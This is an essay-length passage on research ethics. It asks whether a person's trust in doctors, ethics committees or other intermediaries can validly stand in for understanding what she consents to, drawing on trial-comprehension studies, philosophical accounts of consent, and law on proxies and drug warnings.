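# Authorizing what one cannot understand: consent through a trusted intermediary

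## Consent, understanding and the people who judge for others

In consent through a trusted intermediary, a person permits something they cannot assess because someone they trust can assess it. Patients rely on this kind of consent when they join drug trials, as do people who give blood or tissue for research. The principal is the person or group whose permission an action needs because it affects them or their rights. The intermediary is the person or body that evaluates the action for them, such as a doctor, a relative, a panel of experts, or an ethics committee, which must approve research on people before it starts.

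The Reinforcement of Closure of Stoma Site trial, a British surgical trial, is an ordinary example. It enrolled patients about to have surgery to close a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The closed wound can leave a weak place where a hernia forms. The trial randomly assigned patients to the standard operation or to one that added a biological mesh to strengthen the site. A research ethics committee had approved the trial, and the patients received an information sheet and signed a form.

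Jenkins, Calvert and Draper (2020), in *Potential research participants’ use of information during the consent process*, interviewed thirteen of these patients at a Birmingham hospital. One, a year into the trial, said: "I just, kind of, go with what the doctors tell me". No patient reported asking more than one question before agreeing, and two reported asking none. Another had preferred not to hear about the disadvantages, in case they became a reason to refuse. The patients quoted about trust talk about doctors and medical staff, and none mentions the committee, although it had judged the trial before any doctor could offer it. Thirteen people from one clinic cannot show how common this attitude is. But it is hard to see how these patients could have judged for themselves whether the mesh worked, which was the central question, since the surgeons were running the trial to find out.

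### What consent does and what it requires

Consent turns an operation that would otherwise be an assault into treatment. Philosophers sometimes call this change the moral magic of consent. A plainer word is authorization, an act by which a person, the principal, makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe valid consent as waiving a right, so that an act that would have violated the right no longer does.

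According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing a particular thing "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer has not consented to being touched for other reasons. The stoma patient who went along with the doctors seemed to the interviewers to miss the difference between treatment and trial. If so, the patient arguably agreed to something other than what happened.

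Bioethicists usually name three conditions for valid consent, meaning consent that actually authorizes an act. The first is capacity, the ability to take in the relevant information and decide. When a patient lacks capacity, the authority usually passes to a proxy or to instructions the patient wrote earlier.

Voluntariness, the second condition, rules out coercion, which most philosophers define roughly as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she agrees. Medical ethics sets a stricter standard. A patient whose own doctor runs the study may fear for her care if she declines, and many ethicists doubt her consent even if the doctor neither made nor intended a threat. The same worry applies whenever the trusted person also wants the answer to be yes.

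The third condition, understanding, causes most of the trouble. The Nuremberg Code, which an American military tribunal issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, required "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" for an enlightened decision. Later guidelines turned this into long lists of things to tell people. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26. Courts have variously required doctors to disclose what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know given her own values.

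Most of these rules rest on what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, that a researcher must tell a participant certain things because her consent is invalid unless she understands them. They reject this view and argue that she must understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They treat the researcher's duty to disclose the risks as separate, meant to stop him from steering her decision by withholding information. The legitimacy of most intermediaries depends on whether trust can make up for what a person does not understand.

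What each condition requires varies from case to case. A surgeon proposing an irreversible operation owes the patient much more explanation than a nurse drawing blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that raise the requirements: risk, lasting consequences, controversy over values, the intimacy of the body part involved, and a practitioner who has conflicting interests or works without supervision. Ethics committees provide supervision, so on this view good oversight already replaces some of the scrutiny that patients would otherwise need to do themselves.

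### What trial participants understand

The evidence on understanding is mostly about clinical trials and is discouraging. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. In some groups, the respondents were parents or guardians who had consented for a child.

| What participants had to grasp | Share who did, as pooled by Tam and colleagues |
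|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization | 52.1% |

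Only 54.9% of participants could name even one risk, and the share who understood had not risen in thirty years. Participants did best on questions about their own position in the trial, such as their right to refuse or leave, and worst on its design, where an outsider most needs expert help. Mistakes about design can be harmful. In a survey of American cancer patients in trials, which Millum and Bromwich cite, 29% agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure, although there would be little need for the trial if this had been proven.

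The pooled figures are old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published an update in PLOS ONE, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, but the journal withdrew it the following year (*Retraction*, 2025), so its numbers are not reliable. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed fourteen studies without pooling them and found widely varying results. Correct answers on randomization ranged from 10% in an Argentine rheumatology study to 96% in one group of Americans eligible for an HIV vaccine trial. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% scored high when tested. A principal's belief that she has understood is therefore poor evidence that she has.

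The exact percentages are doubtful and could be too high or too low. The largest group in the analysis by Tam and colleagues, 1,789 people from an American cholesterol trial, answered about five years after they consented, so their wrong answers may reflect forgetting more than poor understanding at the time. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, examined the tools used in 148 studies and found only three of high measurement quality. The most popular, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, rated relatively low.

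Better materials may help. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe the usual forms as long, legalistic and written at the reading level of an American sixteen-year-old. In *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, a study of digital consent materials in several countries, average comprehension scores were between 82 and 85 out of 100. The pregnant women scored lowest on risks and benefits, at 70.5. But the researchers used an adapted version of that same questionnaire, and an average score is not the same as the share of people who understood a given point, so these results cannot simply replace the numbers in the table.

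Even on a generous reading, many participants understand less than the guidelines require. If the standard view is right, much ordinary research proceeds without valid consent, which most people would call a grave wrong. Yet Millum and Bromwich point out that there has been no outcry. They cite a panel of experts who agreed on the facts that a donor to a biobank, a store of tissue for research, must understand. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors still did not understand all of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them. Either the experts had grown complacent or they did not fully believe that donors must understand every fact on the list.

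### Relying on what others know

Clearer forms can solve only part of the problem, because some of the difficulty lies in the subject. A full list of serious risks can make a form too long for anyone to absorb, and some risks are hard to understand however well they are explained. In research on anonymized health records, for example, the main danger is a failure of data security, which few patients could judge reliably.

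The general term for this condition is epistemic dependence, which means relying on other people for a belief whose grounds one cannot check. The classic account is the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. Hardwig began with things he believed without holding the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could have looked into any one of these beliefs but not all of them, and for many he lacked the training to weigh the evidence.

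Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, then she has good reasons to hold it too, although her reasons are about the expert and not the subject. Anyone who denies this has to say that most of what educated people believe is irrational. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a layperson who insists on working everything out for herself will often end up with worse-grounded beliefs. Many readers have found this conclusion uncomfortable. Experts depend on others too, and Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone or vouched for every part of it.

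The argument is weak on how a layperson gets good reasons to think well of an expert whose work she cannot judge. She has to rely on other signs, such as training, record, honesty and the opinion of other experts, and she depends on other people for most of those too. Still, the argument shows that trusting a competent doctor about a mesh can be a reasonable way to form a belief about it.

Hardwig's theory, though, is about belief. A patient may have excellent reasons to believe that an operation is safe and still not want it.

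### A good decision and an authorized one

Any arrangement with an intermediary therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the intermediary's judgment is good, and the intermediary's competence, honesty and record bear on that. The second is whether that judgment, or the principal's reliance on it, counts as the principal's permission. This depends on what the principal has said or done, or on a rule that gives someone else the authority to speak for her.

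A decision can be good for someone who has not authorized it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a capable adult who refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability. He has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. The surgeon's judgment is better than the patient's, probably even by the patient's own standards, but medical practice still forbids strapping him to the bed. A second surgeon who agreed would strengthen the case that the operation is good for him, but would not supply the permission he has refused. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Julian Savulescu have defended forced care in somewhat similar cases, on the ground that a choice made in ignorance is not fully the person's own. Even if they are right that force can be justified, the man has not consented to the operation.

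The opposite case comes from Millum and Bromwich. A researcher tests a drug that has four risks. She knows of two, nobody yet knows of the others, and her ignorance is not negligent. She tells a volunteer about the two and warns him that there may be unknown ones. He understands this and takes the drug. His consent is valid. Suppose one of the unknown risks is liver failure, and he suffers it. A competent committee may have approved giving him the drug, and the decision turned out terribly, but he still authorized it. If the researcher had known of the third risk and not told him, his consent would have been invalid, even if that risk never harmed him.

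Permission matters for more than its tendency to produce good decisions, though Plato came close to the opposite view when he compared ruling a city to medicine, where the sick man goes to the physician and does as he is told. If consent existed only to protect patients from harm, it would be unnecessary whenever an intermediary could protect them better than they could protect themselves. The encyclopedia lists several other purposes: autonomy, preventing deceit and abuse, preventing people from having arbitrary power over one another, and a person's special claim over her own body. Each has its difficulties. Autonomy explains the refused operation badly, because a choice that rests on a factual mistake is hardly autonomous. But most of these purposes explain better than protection does why a capable Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that every doctor thinks she needs.

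The committee in the stoma trial dealt with the first question, whether the trial was reasonable to offer. Its approval allowed the surgeons to ask patients for consent, but a surgeon who put a mesh into a patient who had not agreed would still have wronged that patient, however sound the committee's reasoning. United States regulations let a review board waive the consent requirement for some low-risk research. The board is then deciding that the study may go ahead without the participants' permission, not consenting on their behalf, and that decision needs its own justification. A proxy for an unconscious patient is different, because the law treats the proxy's consent as the patient's.

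## Deciding whether trust can take the place of understanding

Unlike patients who need a proxy, the stoma patients could decide for themselves, and they chose to go along with the doctors. Anyone who sets up an intermediary for capable adults has to know whether this kind of consent authorizes anything. Several philosophers and bioethicists have argued that it does, but for quite different reasons, so an arrangement that satisfies one of them may not satisfy another.

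### Choosing how to choose

The bioethicist Mark Sheehan argued in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011) that a person can autonomously leave a decision to someone else. His example is Fred, who asks his companion at a restaurant to order for him, without knowing what will arrive. They can agree on terms, such as whether the companion must consult Fred before ordering and whether Fred may send the dish back. If fish arrives, it would be odd to complain that the companion had overridden Fred's will, because Fred had decided how they would choose the meal.

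Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Respecting a person's autonomy means respecting the decisions she makes about her own life.
2. Some of those decisions are about how to decide: alone, after taking advice, or by leaving the choice to someone else.
3. A person can make a decision of that sort freely and with the information it calls for.
4. So respecting her autonomy includes respecting her decision to let someone else choose.

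Sheehan defended broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a range of future research on her tissue and a governing body chooses the projects. He denied that this was a diluted form of consent. The donor makes a different choice from a patient who agrees to one trial, but her choice has to meet the ordinary standards of informed consent. Similarly, Fred, who lets his companion order for him, doesn't need to know how the kitchen cooks the fish, but he should know something about his companion.

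It is hard to deny that people may choose how their decisions are made. Investors give fund managers discretion to trade for them, and a patient under anaesthetic leaves the surgeon to choose between techniques once the tissue is visible. These cases also help answer the objection that a meal is too trivial an example to prove anything. An investor can lose her savings, and a patient may have to live with the surgeon's choice permanently, yet few people think that the manager or the surgeon wrongs them merely by making the detailed choices.

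The complaint is stronger when applied to the end of the example. Fred let his companion order for him, but he can look at the dish when it comes and decide not to eat it. A tissue donor may have no such chance, because the committee may approve a project and the laboratory may run it without her ever hearing of it. Fred's case therefore best supports delegation where the principal can still review what was chosen or withdraw. Where she can do neither, surgery is the closer comparison, and surgical patients usually know what the operation is and what it is for, even when they leave the technique to the surgeon.

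Sheehan's conclusion also falls a little short of what an intermediary needs. Respecting a woman's decision to delegate does not by itself give her delegate's choice the same power over her rights as her own choice would have. That takes a further premise, which does not hold for every right. The standard counterexample is slavery. John Stuart Mill held that nobody can bind himself by selling himself as a slave, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. In the milder case of marriage, a woman may ask her parents to find her a husband, and may trust their judgement above her own, but she still has to say yes herself.

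It is an open question how many bodily rights resemble marriage in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that raise the requirements for consent, such as lasting consequences and the intimacy of the body part. These factors seem a sensible guide to which decisions principals should keep for themselves.

### Trust compared with information

In *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?* (2017), Nana Kongsholm and Klemens Kappel compared consent a person gives because she trusts someone with consent she gives because she has weighed the details. They judged both by four values that valid consent should protect: autonomy, voluntariness, freedom from manipulation and freedom from exploitation. They concluded that trust-based consent protects these values no less than information-based consent does.

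For an intermediary, the useful version of the argument would be:

1. Consent based on information is valid when it sufficiently protects the four values.
2. Consent based on trust protects them equally well.
3. So consent based on trust is valid wherever consent based on information would be.

The case for letting trust take the place of understanding seems strong as far as autonomy is concerned. Someone who studies a form and misreads it governs her own life no better than someone who picks a competent adviser.

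Information has little effect on whether consent is voluntary, since a prisoner who joins a study under threat has not agreed freely however well he understands it. Trust can make consent less voluntary. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that patients often decide while weak and distressed, among people who seem to know more than they do and whom they badly want not to offend. A patient who says she trusts her doctor may mean that she does not dare refuse.

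Anyone who relies on information also relies on whoever supplied it. Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, notes that people would hardly believe what a researcher told them if they did not trust the researcher. He therefore regards trust and information as two dimensions of one consent, and finds it puzzling to treat them as rival kinds. This partly answers the worry that trust invites manipulation, because a dishonest researcher can slant a leaflet as easily as he can put on a kindly manner. But a leaflet is easier to check than a manner, because the patient can show it to a second doctor.

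A passage in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* offers a partial remedy. It holds that we always trust someone on the condition that he could reveal his relevant actions and motives to us. A practical check, then, is to ask whether the principal would still trust the intermediary if she saw everything he was doing and why.

The claim that trust protects people as well as information does is weakest on exploitation, and Kongsholm's own research helps to show why. Her doctoral thesis, *Beyond "Good Governance"* (2017), draws on interviews with researchers and biobank donors in rural Pakistan. She argues that trust protects autonomy at least as well as information does. She also argues that research ethics usually judges exploitation by how harms and benefits are divided between researcher and participant, and so overlooks the social and cultural circumstances that make people easy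 to take advantage of.

According to ScienceNordic's *Patients in Pakistan donate DNA to European research*, some of these donors thought their samples would go towards treatments for their sick children, and some even expected the children to travel abroad for a cure. Giving a sample does a donor little physical harm, so someone who counted only harms might see nothing wrong. But a parent who believes this has agreed to something that is not on offer, rather than trusting an expert to judge the genetic research for her. Zainab Sheikh, who studied research participants in Denmark and Pakistan, also warns that casual talk of trust in policy documents can hide basic inequalities in access to healthcare.

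Matthew Cote, a physician who commented on Segerdahl's essay, raised a difficulty that applies in rich countries too. Patients trust doctors because they expect doctors to pursue the patient's good. In most research, doctors cannot promise this, because they do not know whether the new treatment is better and they need participants to finish the study. The belief behind the trust is then partly false. Fred's companion, by contrast, gains nothing if Fred eats the fish. An ethics committee has less of this conflict than the recruiting doctor because it does not need the recruits, although a committee at the hospital running the trial may have some stake in it. The objection therefore concerns whom the principal should trust, and leaves open whether trust can ever be enough.

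Even if trust-based consent is as good as information-based consent, it may not be valid, because on the standard view much information-based consent is itself invalid. Kongsholm and Kappel give good reasons to stop treating trust as second best, but deciding whether it is good enough requires an account of what a consenting person has to understand.

### Understanding the act and understanding its context

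Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), divides the understanding condition in two. Under the Description Understanding Condition, a person validly consents to an action only if she understands a rudimentary description of it. Under the Context Understanding Condition, she must understand the action's purposes, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the relevant alternatives. A man who knows nothing about his operation except that the surgeon will remove his prostate meets the first condition but not the second.

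Dougherty's case for the context condition builds on an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. Whether the pedestrian's choice excuses the officials depends on what they did beforehand, for example, whether they publicized the danger.

Dougherty draws a general principle from this. If one person has a duty to help another decide, and a breach of that duty explains the other's choice, the first person cannot use that choice to justify interfering with the other's body or property. He imagines a physician who does not mention that removing the prostate causes sterility. The patient is unwilling to become sterile but signs the form, and the physician cannot appeal to his signature. Under the context condition, consent also fails when it results from the person being in too poor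 a position to give it, even if the doctor could not have improved that position.

The causal wording matters for people who consent on trust. Suppose a surgeon leaves a minor side effect out of a leaflet, but his patient trusts him and would have agreed whatever it contained. On Dougherty's principle, she could not say that she consented because of the omission, but she could still accuse him of negligence, because he took the chance that the information mattered to her.

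Suppose the surgeon is secretly paid for every patient he recruits. The patient consented because she trusted him, and she might not have trusted him had she known about the payment. Hiding facts about the intermediary therefore seems to undermine the consent of a principal who relies on trust, just as hiding side effects undermines the consent of one who weighs the details.

Dougherty is less sure of the description condition than of the context condition. It seems possible to consent to a surprise without grasping even the basic nature of what will happen. For example, someone might let a friend plan her birthday and ask not to be told the plan. Dougherty is still inclined to accept the description condition, but he thinks the case for it is much weaker than other writers have supposed.

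Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, takes Dougherty to require both kinds of understanding and argues that either can be enough on its own, at least as far as changing rights and duties is concerned. He then adds a third kind of information, by way of a comparison with delegation:

1. Consent and delegation are related acts, since each changes what someone else may rightly do.
2. Delegation often depends on trust, and not on a description of what the delegate will do or on its purposes, risks and benefits.
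3. So information that someone is trustworthy can satisfy the understanding condition for consent, as description and context can.

The comparison holds up best for risks and benefits. A patient with good evidence that a committee is competent, honest and independent has reason to think a trial's risks are acceptable, even if she could not list them. If the context condition exists to put her in a good position to decide, this evidence helps do that, and it is not obvious why only a list of risks could.

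Trust is a weaker substitute for a description of the act. A patient who knows that her surgeon is honest may still not know which organ he is about to remove. Delegation also normally involves a description, if only of the task. An employer who leaves her travel to an assistant trusts him to choose flights and hotels, but she has not given him permission to sell her car. Even the friend planning the birthday knows that certain things are out of bounds.

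Trust in expertise also doesn't cover one part of the context, the patient's values. Surgeons can judge whether a mesh prevents hernias, but whether a smaller chance of a hernia is worth a greater chance of some other complication depends partly on how much the patient minds each of them. A panel may know both probabilities exactly without knowing how she weighs the two outcomes. To settle the trade-off as well, an intermediary must either know her values or have a rule for estimating them.

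Martin writes of trustworthiness rather than trust. The difference matters because someone who trusts a fraud doesn't have information that the fraud is trustworthy, only a false belief. But not every disappointment cancels a permission. If Fred simply overrated his companion's taste, he has still let the companion order. If the companion lied to him about knowing the restaurant, Fred has a real complaint about how the companion got his agreement. Millum and Bromwich draw the same line in their drug example between a risk that nobody knew about and one that the researcher hid.

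### Trials that reviewers have already found to be in the patient's interest

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan gave an argument that relies on review and hardly needs trust at all. In *Does informed consent to research require comprehension?* (2003) he began with the cost of the standard view. Given how little participants understand, enforcing it would put valuable research at risk, and so anyone who wants to enforce it owes an impressive justification. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out his argument and then rejects it. In outline it goes:

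1. Understanding matters because it gives participants the opportunity to protect their own interests.
2. Some trials have passed independent review and offer participants a favourable balance of risk and benefit, even when one counts only the benefits to the participants themselves. These trials serve the participants' clinical interests anyway.
3. A participant who misjudges that balance therefore loses no protection.
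4. So if she is competent, agrees voluntarily and has received the relevant information, her consent is valid in spite of the mistake.

Sreenivasan restricted the claim to trials that comply with the regulations and have moved beyond Phase I, the early stage of testing in people. The argument would suit any ethics committee, because it lets the committee's assessment make up for the one the participant failed to make.

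Bromwich replies that almost no trial qualifies. Consider a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two accepted treatments when doctors sincerely disagree about which is better. The random assignment itself seems to add no risk, since in ordinary care a patient might get either treatment depending on which doctor she saw. Collecting the data does add risk, because researchers order extra blood tests, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures that have no direct benefit for the patient. On Bromwich's account, the condition therefore excludes all of the earliest trials and most of the later ones.

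A few studies do qualify, such as quality improvement projects that need only the results of ordinary care. Sreenivasan was concerned with the therapeutic misconception, in which patients confuse the aims of research with those of treatment. Bromwich observes that patients in these studies are correct if they think the procedures aim at their own good, so there is no misconception to excuse.

This last point seems a little too quick. A patient can be right that a study serves her interests and still have no idea how large its risks are, and Sreenivasan's conclusion could still hold for her. But few participants are in her position. The argument cannot be extended to all low-risk research, because participants' interests would no longer be fully protected, and that protection made their ignorance harmless. An ethics committee that approves an ordinary trial has usually judged that the risks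 are reasonable given the value of the knowledge. Sreenivasan's argument needs a different finding, that the trial is good for this participant even if nobody learns anything from it.

Sreenivasan also suggested, more boldly, that because an ignorant refusal to join a trial is plainly valid, an ignorant agreement should be valid too when reliable independent judgement finds the balance of risks and benefits favourable. Bromwich replies that a patient who ignorantly refuses a procedure may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated her rights, because nobody has touched her. If she ignorantly agrees and the procedure goes ahead, someone has intruded on her body without her knowing permission, which can wrong her even if the procedure does her good.

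The distinction between a good decision and an authorized one applies here too, and it counts against any intermediary that relies on good results alone. However, Bromwich does not want to bring back the full list of facts. She says she can sell her laptop without understanding what the buyer plans to do with it or the true balance of risk and benefit in the sale, but she cannot permit something while having no idea what she is permitting.

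### Consent to uses that nobody has described

Broad consent is the hard case for that last requirement, because nobody can describe research that nobody has yet designed. Bjørn Hofmann and Timothy Caulfield are among those who have objected to consent this general, and a common way to put the objection is that the donor signs a blank cheque. The reasoning is:

1. Consent permits an action only under a description that the consenting person has accepted.
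2. A donor who agrees to unspecified future research has accepted no description of any particular project.
3. So she has consented to none of the projects.

O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), gives both the best support for this objection and the best reason to doubt that it is decisive. She argues that a person consents to a proposition describing what someone will do, and does not thereby consent to everything the proposition implies. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue, and objected when they learned that the hospital had removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill holds that the parents were right as a point of logic. A committee that chooses a project for a donor therefore cannot simply assume that she consented to it when she signed.

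But she also concludes that wholly specific consent is an illusion, because any description leaves something out and one could go on adding detail forever. Even a patient who signs a ten-page form leaves a great deal to other people's discretion. If leaving something unspecified invalidated consent, no consent would be valid, so we have to decide which gaps are tolerable. The summary of Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007) similarly states that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

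The philosopher Tom Walker, whom Dougherty quotes, holds that a patient must understand what the doctor will do under every description that would make it wrong to act without consent specifically to that. Removing a child's organs plainly seems to be such a description for most parents, while a laboratory's choice of enzyme for a blood sample plainly is not. Research for military purposes, or on a trait that a donor's community considers shameful, may well need specific consent too. If so, a broad consent form should name or exclude such uses before it leaves the rest to a committee.

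Sheehan's account suggests another answer to the blank cheque objection. The donor has not consented to each project and does not need to, because she has given the committee the power to choose, and its use of that power gives each project permission. A signed blank cheque also gives a kind of permission, but most people would call it reckless because it has no upper limit, whoever holds it can fill it in, and the signer may find out too late to stop it. A biobank can limit what it does, name the body that chooses, and let donors withdraw.

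Whether a donor needs stricter consent depends on what the restriction would protect. Árnason (2011), writing about population-wide genetic databases, asks whether restricted consent is likely to protect important individual interests. O'Neill, in the discussion of her own paper, accepted that general consent with proper safeguards should cover later studies of anonymous data, and thought insisting on specific consent there was absurd. Donors have more to lose when their names stay attached to their data.

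O'Neill's answers rest on her view that consent matters because it gives "reasonable assurance" that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Many bioethicists value consent because it supports individual autonomy. She doubts this, since "autonomy" has dozens of meanings and consent procedures protect a timid, conventional choice just as much as a bold and reflective one. For consent to give that assurance, the patient needs a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw her consent where possible. A patient who stops reading early has judged that she knows enough, and nobody has deceived her.

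This view of trust is generous, because extra information protects only the people who ask for it, and the stoma patients hardly asked. A Pakistani father who already believes that his child will get treatment has no reason to ask whether it is true. O'Neill's earlier paper partly addresses this problem by giving institutions more responsibility. She considers splitting consent into two stages, with public consent to the system and only limited individual consent to particular acts within it. Requests for consent that lack "a trustworthy background", she warns, may "legitimate nothing". People also need simple ways to check that what happens matches what they agreed to, even if they rarely use them. A principal who trusts such a system needs to know less herself because other people can catch what she misses.

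### What the principal must still grasp

These accounts disagree most about how much of the action itself the principal has to understand.

| Account | About the action | About the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | What sort of decision she is leaving to someone else | Who will choose, and on what terms |
| Martin | Possibly nothing more, if she has information that the other party is trustworthy | Who the other party is, and what makes them trustworthy |
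| Sreenivasan, for trials that benefit participants | A basic description, such as "injections" | What it means to consent |
| Millum and Bromwich | What she is permitting | That she is consenting, and how to give or refuse consent |
| O'Neill | A limited amount of accurate information, with more on request | How to learn more, and how to take consent back |
| Dougherty | Purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives, and probably a basic description | Whatever else she needs to be in a good enough position to decide |

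Only Dougherty's account clearly requires the principal to understand the risks and benefits, and Martin's reply gives some reason to accept good evidence about the intermediary instead. Anyone designing an arrangement that relies on this reply should make sure each principal understands at least four things about the delegation.

- **That she is delegating.** She should know that she is leaving a judgement to someone else. In the Sri Lankan genomic study that *All you Need is Trust?* describes, some participants agreed in the knowledge that they did not fully understand, while others agreed under clear misapprehensions about how they would benefit. Only the first group could have been delegating.
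- **To whom.** A patient who trusts her surgeon has not thereby trusted a committee she has never heard of, or a company that later buys the samples. She should know who will judge, and whether they gain if the answer is yes.
- **Over what range.** She needs a description of the outer limits in words that she and the intermediary understand alike. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Millum and Bromwich require the two parties to share an understanding of how the consent has changed what each owes the other. The parents at Alder Hey did not share one with the hospital.
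- **How to stop.** She should know how to withdraw and what withdrawal can no longer undo. Gille and Brall (2021) hold that where donors no longer trust a biobank, it lacks the legitimacy to use data that they gave under open consent. A donor who has lost her trust and does not know how to leave is then still supplying data on a permission that has lost its basis.

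## Choosing the kind of intermediary and the standard it applies

How much a principal has to understand about an arrangement depends largely on how much of the decision she has handed over. Intermediaries play four main roles, which are easiest to tell apart by who gives final approval.

An adviser informs the principal and leaves the choice to her. For example, an engineer hired to inspect a house may report that the roof needs replacing, but the client decides whether to buy the house. A screener removes unreasonable options before the principal sees the choices. The ethics committee in the stoma trial was a screener, and each patient still gave final consent.

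A delegate chooses within a mandate. Suppose a collector who cannot tell an antique chair from a good copy sends a dealer to an auction with a list of lots and a limit of £5,000. When the dealer's bid wins, the collector has bought a chair without yet knowing which one. Under broad consent, a biobank's committee similarly chooses which studies may use donors' tissue. A surrogate decides for someone who lacks the capacity to decide, as when a husband decides whether doctors should keep his unconscious wife on a ventilator.

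| Role | Who gives the final yes | If the intermediary says no | If the principal says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The principal | She may go ahead anyway | Nothing happens |
| Screener | The principal | She never receives the offer | Nothing happens |
| Delegate | The delegate, within the mandate | The delegate picks something else, or nothing | The mandate ends, if she speaks in time |
| Surrogate | The surrogate | The treatment normally does not go ahead | Her refusal may have no legal force, though it is still evidence of what she wants |

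An intermediary's title is a poor guide to what the intermediary can decide. In Singapore, a person can appoint a legal proxy to act for her after she loses capacity. But according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), doctors there need not follow the proxy's instructions about resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests instead. On that question the proxy is closer to an adviser, and a patient who expected the proxy to decide would be mistaken.

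### The doctor between the drug maker and the patient

One intermediary can also both screen and advise. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a drug maker normally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in 1966 in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a case about a woman whose eyes chloroquine had damaged. The doctor, who can understand a technical warning and knows the patient's history, screens out unsuitable drugs and advises the patient about the rest. The patient still gives final consent, and the doctor still owes her an explanation, because the doctrine settles only what the manufacturer owes.

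American courts have made exceptions to the rule that a drug company need only warn the doctor, mostly where the doctor was not really judging whether the drug suited the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had judged whether the vaccine suited that child, so the company could not rely on having warned doctors. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts made an exception for the contraceptive pill, partly because women often choose it themselves and may see the prescriber only once a year. New Jersey's highest court made one in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients. The exception for mass vaccination has fairly wide support, but most states have not followed Massachusetts or New Jersey.

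Under the test these cases provide for designing an arrangement, if a company may tell people less because an expert will judge for them, an expert must actually judge for each person. The advertising exception adds a concern about independence, since a doctor whose patient asks for a drug by name is under some pressure to prescribe it.

### Screening and the charge of paternalism

Screeners turn down things that some people would have accepted. When an ethics committee rejects a trial as too risky, a capable adult who understands the risks and wants to join anyway loses the chance. Franklin Miller, a bioethicist, and Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher, defended this power in *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics* (2007). They accepted that it was paternalistic, and called it group soft paternalism. Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice only when the person is in no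 position to make it properly, for example because she has misunderstood the facts. Applied to a group, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people whom researchers invite into trials cannot easily judge the risks, and many mistake research for treatment.
2. Nobody can cheaply and reliably pick out the ones who can judge.
3. A protective rule must therefore cover everyone or no one.
4. The rule is justified if the harm it spares the people who would have chosen badly outweighs what it costs the others.

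The studies of what trial participants understand support the first step. The second is more doubtful, because researchers could test volunteers, though the tests would cost money and be imperfect. Prescription laws rest on similar reasoning. They require a pharmacologist to see a doctor for a drug she understands better than the doctor does, and few people object.

Sarah Edwards, Simon Kirchin and Richard Huxtable had already argued against such power in *Research Ethics Committees and Paternalism* (2004). They argued that a competent adult can best judge which risks are reasonable for her, and that a committee does not assess individual volunteers' competence. Some volunteers knowingly accept high risks. In 2020, tens of thousands of people told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they would let researchers infect them with the coronavirus to test vaccines.

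The objection seems right about some rejections and wrong about others. A committee may turn down a trial because researchers could answer the same question more safely with a lower dose. No volunteer has a reason to prefer the riskier version, so the committee overrides nobody's values. If the committee turns down a trial that is well designed, useful and dangerous, it is deciding how much a volunteer may give up for other people. Its members know no more about that than she does. Miller and Wertheimer's argument still gives the committee some reason to refuse when most volunteers would not grasp the danger, but that reason weakens as volunteers become better informed.

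### What a screener or surrogate should aim at

An adviser or a delegate can usually ask the principal what she wants. Screeners rarely meet her, and surrogates act when she can no longer answer, so both need a standard to apply. American ethics committees must find that a study's risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge it may produce.

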